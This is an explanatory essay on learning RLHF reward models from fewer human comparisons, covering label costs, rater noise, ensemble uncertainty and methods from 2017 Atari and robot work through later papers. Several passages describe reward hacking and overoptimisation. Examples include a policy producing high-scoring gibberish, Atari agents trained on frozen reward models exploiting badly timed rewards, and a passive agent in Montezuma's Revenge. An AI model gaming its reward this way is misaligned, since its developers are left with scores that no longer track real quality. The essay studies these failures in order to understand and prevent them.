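# Learning reward models from less human feedback, and why their robustness matters

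## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons, and what the comparisons cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores any output. The score is meant to predict how much people would prefer that output. Developers then train the system, called the policy, to produce outputs with high scores. The method became popular in 2017 through experiments with games and simulated robots. By 2023 it was the main technique for fine-tuning large language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses.

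Each comparison takes a person's time, and a good reward model can need tens of thousands of them, so a long line of research has tried to reduce that number. But a reward model trained on fewer comparisons is useful only if its scores remain accurate on the outputs it scores during later training, which often differ from the ones people compared.

### Goals that are easier to judge than to write down

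Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is a number that measures how well the learner did. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nothing comparable exists for a summary of a news article. Gleave and Irving (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that a good summary must be truthful and leave things out, and that deciding which part of the article matters most is a value judgement. Translation researchers long used a formula called BLEU, which counts overlaps with a reference translation. It works tolerably as a measurement, but Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that systems trained directly to maximise such measures produce degenerate output.

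They proposed learning the reward from the user, who often has only an implicit grasp of the goal. They explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Someone who can't write a decent poem about a goldfish can still choose between two such poems. The obvious alternative is to show the machine what to do, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that demonstrations require a person who is good at the task, and that a system that learns from them struggles to outperform that person.

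Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. The two can be equally hard for a yes-or-no question, though Leike and colleagues think checking becomes easier again once the user also asks for an explanation. Even when checking is easier, it can still be difficult. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

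### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually start with a language model pretrained to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on answers that people wrote. The fine-tuned model is a reasonable starting policy for RLHF, which has three steps.

A person compares two answers to the same prompt, generated by the policy or by several models, and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The dataset records the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, but not the reason for the choice, which could have been the right name, the caution or the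 length.

Next comes the reward model. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in a layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. To connect these numbers with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952, under which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \text{chance that a person picks } y_w = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

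Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(d)$$

Suppose the model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. If the person does, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the person picks the other answer, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31, and the correction to the score difference is about 2.7 times as strong, in the opposite direction. If 73 of every 100 raters chose the first answer, the two corrections would balance at a difference of almost exactly 1, so the difference between two scores reflects how divided people are.

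Comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, because the formula gives the same prediction for scores of 101.2 and 100.2 as for 1.2 and 0.2. A score on its own therefore has no meaning. Comparisons also don't directly record how much better one answer is. Casper and colleagues give the example of two types of output, A and B. Raters always value A at 1. They value B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook it and value it at 0 in the other 60%. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted model scores A higher.

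### Training the policy, and the penalty that restrains it

In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm, often one called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Liu and colleagues warn that maximising the score alone lets the policy drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

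$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $\pi$'s outputs have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over answers from $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

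The policy that maximizes this objective shows the effect of $\tau$. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1. With $\tau = 1$, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\tau = 0.1$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. If the reward model mistakenly scores an answer one point too high, that answer's probability relative to the other is too high by the same factor.

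### What a comparison costs

Gleave and Irving measure the effort in working time. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take 8,333 hours, or just over four years for one person working 40 hours a week. They chose 100,000 because an earlier project had used slightly fewer to train a model whose summaries beat human-written ones. They thought a tenth as many would work tolerably well.

A comparison may take less than five minutes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, reports between 10 seconds and five minutes per pair, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Some of the annotators were the researchers themselves, so the price is a poor guide to what an outside buyer would pay. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives $0.50 to $1.00 per example, citing a 2021 source. *Human or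 Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per sample by dividing what one lab paid crowdworkers in 2022 by the number of samples it got. Even this newest estimate relies on old wages, and it counts only labour. A buyer also pays for mistakes. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical contract for human data as costing about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out.

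Expert judgement costs far more. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* estimates that AI trainers in the United States earned an average of $31 an hour in early 2026. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI laboratories, gave its own average as $86 an hour in January, according to Angelo's Fortune article *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (2026). Later in the year its average was $111, with doctors earning $110 to $250, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. In October recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported. Advertised rates vary widely, though. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed a median of $300 on one platform and $24 on another on the same day in December.

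A five-minute comparison costs about $2.60 from the average trainer, $9.25 at Mercor's later average and $33 from the attorney. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons would cost $260,000, $925,000 or $3.3 million. Nobody seems to buy 100,000 attorney comparisons, and much expert work now consists of writing hard problems and grading answers against detailed criteria. Still, label efficiency, meaning how good a result a given number of labels produces, matters more as tasks get harder, because the people qualified to label them charge more.

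### How much a label tells

People often disagree about which output is better, which reduces the information each paid label carries. Casper and colleagues report that agreement in early RLHF projects ranged from 63% to 77%. Recent figures look similar. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors judged 50 pairs for each of two tasks and agreed on 80% of the pairs for helpfulness and 60% for summaries, where random choices would agree on about 50%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

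That paper's practical upper bound of 71.4% on the accuracy of a model trained on such labels is too pessimistic. If 83% of experts favour one report in each pair, two experts picked at random will agree about 71% of the time, because either may be in the minority. A model that always chose the majority's favourite would match a random expert 83% of the time, and would match the majority vote of a panel of three even more often. Noisy labels therefore lower the maximum accuracy less than raw agreement suggests, but they increase the number of labels needed to get near it.

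Some of the noise comes from people changing their own judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 58.6% of those where the original preference had been slight. The sample is small, but the result fits the other figures.

The standard way to reduce rater error is to buy several labels per pair. If each rater picks the better answer 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, at three times the cost. But raters' errors may not be independent, and extra labels don't correct an error that most raters share. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions, and that removing the most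 inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

### Four ways to save effort

A developer can use active learning, in which the learner selects comparisons that are meant to teach it more than random pairs would. Statisticians study the same problem under the name experimental design. A developer can also get more from each answer. The labellers for InstructGPT, a model OpenAI released in 2022, ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, according to the course slides *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, presumably in much less time than it would take to judge 36 pairs separately. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe methods that make altered copies of labelled data or draw on unlabelled data.

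Starting from a pretrained model has probably saved the most labeling. Such a model already represents much about language, so the labels only have to teach it which features people like. Gleave and Irving cite a project in which 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a model a writing style that users preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. The remaining option is to have a language model label the examples instead of a person. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that this costs one or two cents per example, so the concern becomes the source of the labels rather than their price.

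### Three ways to be right

Whether a method appears to save labels depends on how one measures the reward model, and the usual measure, accuracy on held-out comparisons, can mislead. Developers set aside some labelled pairs, train on the rest, and count how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. This test is easy to run and interpret, but the held-out pairs come from the same prompts, models and raters as the training pairs, so it doesn't test the reward model on different ones. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the goal is a good policy.

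Gleave and Irving trained reward models on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then also tested them on summaries of news articles, which were out of distribution for those models. A reward model can fail on such inputs even when its labels are good. In the South African president example, a reward model that had learned to favour long, cautious answers would fit the label as well as one that had learned to favour true ones. The difference would only show on a prompt where the long, cautious answer is false. Casper and colleagues stress that many reward functions can fit the same dataset even when it is infinitely large, so more labels of the same kind may never determine which one is right.

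Another kind of correctness applies under optimisation pressure, when a search or training process pushes outputs towards high scores. Suppose a policy can give 1,000 different answers to a prompt, all equally likely at first. The reward model ranks 999 sensible answers perfectly, with scores close to 0, and gives one piece of gibberish a score of 3. A random pair includes the gibberish only 0.2% of the time, so accuracy on held-out pairs is at least 99.8%. But a policy trained only to maximise the score will produce the gibberish every time. A KL penalty with $\tau = 1$ limits the gibberish to about 2% of answers, but the policy then barely shifts towards the best of the sensible answers either. With $\tau = 0.3$, the gibberish makes up 96% of answers.

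This is the hardest of the three properties to achieve, because the errors that matter are no longer a random sample. Unlike a user who types an odd prompt, training in effect searches for the reward model's mistakes, because it tries out answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether a score is high because the answer is good or because the reward model is wrong. Casper and colleagues observe that the reward model tends to be inaccurate away from its training data, "precisely where the policy will learn to go". The failure in the toy example also occurs in real systems. Gleave and Irving cite a language model that learned to write high-scoring gibberish. Researchers call this exploitation of errors reward hacking. They use the term overoptimisation for training past the point where a higher score means lower quality, and later experiments measured where that point lies.

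Testing a reward model's robustness is also expensive, because developers have to train a policy against it and pay people to judge the results. Those people may miss the same problems as the people who supplied the labels. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs helps, but doing it too often wastes labels, and waiting too long lets the policy reach outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Robustness therefore draws on the same budget that the four savings are meant to protect.

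### Two kinds of doubt

It would help to know where a reward model is likely to be wrong. One common approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where their predictions differ. For example, five models might each predict the chance that a person prefers the first answer in each of two pairs.

| | Five predictions | Average | Expected label noise | Variance between models |
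|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pair B | 10%, 90%, 20%, 80%, 50% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The average is the same for both pairs, so a developer who looked only at the average would treat them alike. On pair A, the models all predict roughly even odds. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or disagreement in the labels themselves, and more data wouldn't remove it. On pair B, most of the models make fairly confident predictions that contradict one another. At least some of them must be wrong, and more labels could show which. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from having too little data.

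The last two columns separate label noise from disagreement between the models. For a prediction $p$, the variance of a yes-or-no label is $p(1-p)$, and the expected label noise is the average of this variance over the five models. The disagreement is the variance of the five predictions, which Gleave and Irving use to measure epistemic uncertainty. For both pairs, the two columns add up to 0.25, the total uncertainty of a 50% forecast.

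If there is money for one more label, it should go to pair B. A simpler rule, which picks the pair whose average prediction is least certain, can't distinguish the two pairs and may spend the money on one where the human's choice is close to random. Disagreement between the models could also be a reason to distrust a high score during policy training. Both uses depend on the models making different predictions where they haven't learned the right answer. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because five models built from the same pretrained model can all make the same mistake, and the variance between them will then be close to zero.

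## Atari games and simulated robots trained from a few thousand comparisons

The 2017 experiments that made RLHF popular already used an ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons people should make. A reinforcement learning agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and no person can score all of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore had people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and used a reward model to score the rest. They tried this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the real reward from the agent in all of them.

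### From short clips to a reward

A rater saw two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marked the left or right one as better, or answered "tie" or "can't tell". Raters got short instructions. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to choose the clip in which the robot moved further to the right and, if the clips tied, the one in which it was higher. Atari raters first played the game themselves for five minutes. Raters took three to five seconds per answer on average.

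The reward model scores every time step. A clip's score is the sum over its steps, and the difference $d$ between the two clips' scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. A robot clip has 15 to 60 steps, and one answer shows only which clip's total should be larger, so the model needs many answers to learn which steps deserve high scores.

The team also changed the formula to allow for careless answers, by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time:

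$$\text{chance that a person picks the first clip} = 0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$$

Under the ordinary formula, if a rater prefers the option that the model scores 10 points lower, the loss is 10, so one mistaken key press can shift the model a lot. The change caps the loss from any single answer at $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.

The policy trained to maximise predicted reward while raters compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model continued to train on their answers. The reward model was an ensemble of three models, each fitted to its own random resample of the labels. For each batch, the software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show the raters, then kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. Labelling was heaviest early on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and the labelling rate halved over the next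 two million frames.

### What the labels bought

| Behaviour | Human comparisons | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors, and an author for two of the tasks |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors |
| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | Authors |
| Cheetah robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Authors |
| Driving level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Authors |

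On the robot tasks, agents trained from 700 human labels did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward. On Atari, agents trained from human labels learned a good deal in most games and matched or beat ordinary training in some, but in Qbert they never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, human labels worked better than the game's own score. An untrained agent rarely passes another car, so it gets almost nothing to learn from the score, but raters rewarded any progress towards passing one. Each of these human-labelled results comes from a single run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

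Training a simulated robot to do a backflip took less than an hour of human labelling. This result matters more than the benchmark scores because nobody had a reward function for a backflip.

According to the abstract, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. The paper's Atari settings are consistent with this figure, since 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million in a training run. The task of driving level with traffic seems to be an exception. Its 1,300 comparisons cover about 65,000 steps of a 4-million-frame run, which is 1.6% even on the reading most favourable to the abstract's claim.

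Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, and that the computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That was reasonable when a label cost less than a cent, but language comparisons cost far more, and harder robot tasks needed many more labels.

### What happened when the team removed a part

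The team removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. These tests used synthetic labels from a program that picked whichever of two clips had the higher true reward.

Choosing queries by disagreement helped in some tasks and hurt in others. The paper calls the rule a crude approximation. Ideally, the rule would pick the queries whose answers are likely to improve the agent most, and disagreement doesn't measure that. For instance, three models may disagree about which of two ways of lying on the floor is better, but the answer will do little to help a robot learn to walk. Later results are also mixed. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that choosing uncertain pairs helped a four-legged robot but made no difference for two simpler ones. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) saw a clear gain when a robot arm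 had to open a drawer and none in several other tasks. Gleave and Irving found that the method didn't help with language models.

Collecting all the labels at the start did more damage. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Presumably the early clips showed many missed balls and few winning shots, so the model learned little beyond the fact that missing is bad. The model then gives high reward to an agent that never misses, and no new labels correct the error. This is a small example of overoptimisation, and it occurred even though every label was correct. Reusing a finished reward model to train a new agent carries the same risk, because the model gets no new labels then either.

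The team would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per second of video. Raters also needed some time to understand what they were looking at, so the team chose the shortest clip length at which viewing took up most of the time spent on each comparison.

Surprisingly, on the robot tasks, a reward model trained only on comparisons between clips did much better than one trained on each clip's exact true reward. True rewards are hard to fit because their scale varies widely, and using comparisons reduces this problem.

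### Exploring before anyone judges

An untrained policy moves more or less at random. Its clips are hard to judge and cover few situations, so the first labels teach the reward model little. PEBBLE therefore starts with a period of exploration without any labels. For 10,000 steps, the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

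Here $s$ is the current state, such as the robot's joint positions and speeds, and $s^{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states in the agent's memory. The robot earns more reward for finding a new posture than for returning to a familiar one, so it has produced varied movements by the time the rater starts comparing them.

PEBBLE also reuses past experience. The 2017 agents learned from recent behaviour and then discarded it, partly because the reward model kept changing, which left old rewards out of date. Lee and colleagues stored all past experience in a replay buffer and rescored all of it each time the reward model changed. They could then train with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from the same experience many times. Each new label also improves the scores of everything the agent has already done, instead of affecting only later experience. In a test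 with the four-legged robot, rescoring improved performance substantially, and exploration improved it further.

With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A rebuilt version of the 2017 method, given up to 2,100 labels, did worse than its own algorithm trained on the true reward. Robot arm tasks were harder, and the experiments used between 2,500 and 50,000 labels on six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs such as opening a window. A program produced all these labels. A person taking four seconds per answer would need 56 hours to give 50,000.

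The authors did act as raters in a few demonstrations. They taught a robot to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200, and Hopper to do a backflip with 50. The 2017 team had used 900 for its backflip. The 18-to-1 ratio is only a rough indication of how much less feedback the newer method needs, because nobody ran the two methods side by side or scored the flips, and both sets of raters knew their own system well.

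In another demonstration, human labels corrected a flaw in a hand-written reward. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both legs.

### The model's own guesses as labels

The replay buffer also contains a practically unlimited supply of pairs that nobody has judged. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added these to PEBBLE's training data, using the reward model's own predictions as labels. It kept a prediction only if the model gave one clip at least a 99% chance of being preferred, or 99.9% in some tasks, which means the clips' scores had to differ by at least about 4.6 or 6.9.

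One such guess changes the model very little. If the model already gives the winner 99%, the correction is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a human label on a pair the model rated 50-50. The guesses add up because each training batch drew four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one. But a confident guess can still be wrong, and training on it makes the model more confident in its mistake. Results got worse when the team lowered the confidence threshold to 95%, and slightly worse when it drew seven unlabelled pairs for each labelled one.

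SURF also makes more training examples from the real labels by cropping clips. It cuts both clips in a pair to the same shorter length, starting from different points, and keeps the original label. The lengths must match because a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each step. The label is usually still correct after a small cut, but not if the cut removed the part where the robot fell over.

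On the window-opening task, SURF needed 400 labels to match SAC trained with the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. On a walking task with only 100 labels, the guesses and the cropping each helped, and they worked best together. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 and 100 labels. A program produced every label in these experiments. Park and colleagues acknowledge that human raters would be ideal but say they make evaluation slow and hard to quantify. SURF probably benefits more than most methods from using a program's labels, because it trains on its own guesses and so can multiply an error in the labels it starts from.

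### Pretraining on related tasks

Hejna and Sadigh took the view that choosing better questions would never save enough, and looked for more data elsewhere. A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers already has much of what it needs to learn about doors. They trained a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier Meta-World tasks, using a technique called meta-learning. Ordinary pretraining would look for settings $\psi$ that do well on the earlier tasks on average. Meta-learning looks for settings that do well after a small adjustment to each task:

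$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big)$$

$D_i$ is the set of comparisons for earlier task $i$, $L$ is the usual loss, and the inner expression is one training step of size $\alpha$ on that task. For a new task, a handful of comparisons and a few of these training steps should be enough. After each round of new labels, the system returns to the pretrained settings and adapts again using all the labels for the new task. Results were worse without this reset.

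On six new tasks, the method had a twentieth as many labels as PEBBLE's largest budgets, at most 2,500 compared with up to 50,000, and still solved almost all of the tasks nearly every time. But the pretraining used 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of ten earlier tasks, or 1.5 million comparisons in all. No human had to label these, because the simulator provided the true reward for every earlier task. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that a developer without such rewards could generate comparisons by assuming that a policy trained for a task behaves better on it than policies trained for other tasks. They also expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better for a new task very different from the old ones.

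The smaller number of comparisons made human raters practical. An expert user trained agents on four tasks, four agents at a time, and labelling took between 22 minutes and an hour per task. PEBBLE, given the same kind of feedback, never learned the window-closing task. In a separate trial, four users gave 48 preferences per agent on a simple reaching task, and pretraining beat PEBBLE for all of them. Performance dropped only when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than about 75% of the time.

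They also moved policies from the simulator to a real robot arm, where pretraining again did better than PEBBLE. With pretraining, the average distance from the goal was about 6 centimetres in both reaching tests, compared with 10.5 and 13 for PEBBLE. In the two block-pushing tests, it was 19 and 6 centimetres, compared with 28 and 17. The appendix defines success as within 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing, so both methods' average distances fell outside the limit in all four tests.

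### Raters that are programs

Most of the reductions in human feedback so far have been shown with scripted raters, which are programs that compare clips in place of people. The simplest adds up the true reward over each clip and always picks the clip with the larger total. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, describes two variants that behave more like human raters. One calls a tie when the totals are close, and the other gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate. Researchers use scripted raters because they answer immediately, cost nothing and let researchers measure success exactly.

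A perfect scripted rater has no aleatoric uncertainty. It can tell apart two clips that differ only slightly, so a label on a close pair is never wasted. Testing with such a rater favors PEBBLE, which normally picks the pairs whose predicted odds are nearest to even. That rule can waste labels when the rater is a person.

Hejna and Sadigh ran into this problem when they asked people for comparisons. The pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical to a human because they differed only slightly in the position of the robot's joints. To get more useful answers, the researchers chose more of the pairs at random and let users skip questions, though skipped questions still counted against the budget. The problem was smaller with their pretrained agents, apparently because these agents went straight to handling the objects, which produced clips that people could tell apart.

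It isn't clear how much to discount results from scripted raters. In the 2017 robot tasks, human labels were between half as useful as synthetic labels and equally useful, except on a four-legged robot, where human labels did better. In many of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. These differences are small compared with claimed sixfold or twentyfold savings in feedback. But the human labels came from contractors and trained a simpler system, and the methods that save the most feedback may also be the most sensitive to errors. Park and colleagues cite *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, for the finding that noisy labels can seriously harm this kind of learning.

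Scripted raters can also change which method looks best. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), some older methods did better with scripted labels than with human ones on easy tasks, and the paper warns that tests with scripted labels can mislead. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one combination of methods did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. Because the differences go both ways, applying a fixed discount to scripted-label results can't correct for them.

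### How strongly a person prefers one clip

Unlike these programs, people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. A developer who logs response times therefore gets some information about how strong a preference is without asking raters more questions. But a slow response may only mean that the rater is slower than others or the text is longer.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with this by comparing response times only within a group, such as the answers of a single rater, and by using only their order. Suppose a rater took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another. Training then pushes the score difference $d_1$ for the quick answer above the difference $d_2$ for the slow one, and both above zero. It does so by maximising the probability of that order under a standard model of rankings:

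$$P = \frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1} + e^{d_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2} + 1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a difference of zero, and it keeps the differences positive. If $d_1$ is 1.7 and $d_2$ is 0.5, the probability is 42%. If the model swapped the two differences, the probability would be 17%, although both predicted winners would still be right. When a group has only one answer, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so answers without response times can also be used.

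On artificial data, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match the ordinary method's accuracy, depending on how the team simulated the choices. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the information in those times. The reduction in comparisons is much smaller than with SURF or pretraining, but raters don't have to do anything extra, and in principle ResponseRank could be combined with either. However, the response times were simulated, and in the robot control tasks the measure of preference strength came from the simulator's rewards. For language models, the team used real agreement between annotators, which requires collecting several labels per pair.

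### Planning behaviour that will be worth judging

All the methods described so far let the agent act and then choose clips from whatever it happened to do. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the agent plan its behaviour partly for what it will teach. Their system learns a model of how the world responds to actions, imagines many courses of action, and gives each one a score:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\hat r_t + \lambda_r u^r_t + \lambda_d u^d_t\big) + \gamma^H \big(\hat q_H + \lambda_q u^q_H\big)$$

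Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $\hat q_H$ is an estimate of the total reward after the planning horizon of $H$ steps. The three $u$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, how the environment behaves, and the long-term estimate, mostly through disagreement among the models in an ensemble. The $\lambda$ weights, which the system adjusts over time, set how much each uncertainty counts, and $\gamma$ gives later steps slightly less weight. The agent takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again.

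UBP2 favours plans with uncertain rewards by adding a bonus to their predicted reward. Ignoring the discount, a plan with a predicted reward of 4 and an uncertainty bonus of 2 scores 6, so it beats a plan with a certain reward of 5. The agent then either finds something better or collects data that lower the prediction. This works only while someone is there to correct the reward model. Once the labels run out, UBP2 switches from planning to an ordinary policy, which gets no bonus for uncertainty.

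UBP2 chooses its questions by the same logic, searching the whole replay buffer and favouring pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty about that reward. This addresses a weakness of the 2017 rule, which could request labels for behaviour that no good agent would ever show.

In tests on Meta-World, UBP2 succeeded earlier than its competitors on most tasks, without pretraining on other tasks or data collected in advance. The rater was again a program with access to the true reward. Nabail and colleagues also prove that the average shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks towards zero as the agent practises. The proof assumes models that estimate their own uncertainty well, but the experiments used ensembles of neural networks, whose members can all make the same mistake. When they do, their agreement makes the estimated uncertainty low, so the planner may not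 try the behaviour that would expose the mistake.

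## A learned reward reused to train a new agent

If a reward model has captured the goal, it should work for any agent, including one that played no part in its training. Leike and colleagues list this as an advantage of learning the reward separately from the policy, because developers could later use the same reward model with a more capable agent. Reuse would also save labels, since one set of comparisons could train many agents.

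### The frozen reward models in Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested the reuse of learned reward models on nine games. They extended the 2017 Atari method by first training the agent to imitate recordings of an expert player, and they collected 6,800 comparisons per game as the agent practised. They then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, kept it fixed, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

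The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, even though it had the finished reward model from its first step and the original began with one fitted to a few hundred comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. Its predicted reward climbed during training in these three games while its game score collapsed. The agent was therefore learning, but it was learning to increase a predicted reward that no longer matched the game score.

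The team published videos of the exploits and traced them to badly timed rewards. A comparison doesn't record which moment made a clip better. When the team plotted learned reward against true reward, the two generally matched closely over stretches of 1,000 steps but less closely over 25 steps, the length of one clip. Suppose a reward model gives points a few steps early, as the player approaches a treasure. In normal play the totals are still correct, because the player takes the treasure after every approach. But an agent that steps forward and back without taking the treasure could collect those points forever.

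Other exploits came from what the human raters wanted. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. These exploits appeared in ordinary runs, with fresh labels throughout. Rater error probably can't explain the frozen-model failures, because the frozen models came from a "best" run, and the team had repeated runs to choose from only where a program labelled clips by their true score.

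While labelling continues, a loophole doesn't last long, because once an agent uses it often, it appears in the clips and the rater can mark it as bad. Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score dip while predicted reward rose during ordinary training, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. They concluded that online feedback is effective against reward hacking in Atari. This holds for the agent in training, but the frozen models came from the same process. The corrections prevented persistent reward hacking by that agent but did not produce a reward that could train a new one.

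### Relearning failure

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the problem more systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the original agent the sampler, because it supplies the clips for comparison, and the new agent the relearner. A relearning failure occurs when a learned reward can't train a relearner from scratch, even though the sampler performs the task well. In their experiments, a program chose between clips at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the true reward.

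One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is little more than forward speed minus effort. Every reward model was trained on 2,000 comparisons. The only difference between settings was how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, up to eight million steps in total. Each setting had ten reward models, and each reward model was used to train five new agents, or relearners. Samplers that trained longer ran better, but their relearners ran worse. A developer who picked the reward model with the best sampler would have picked one of the worst for training a new agent.

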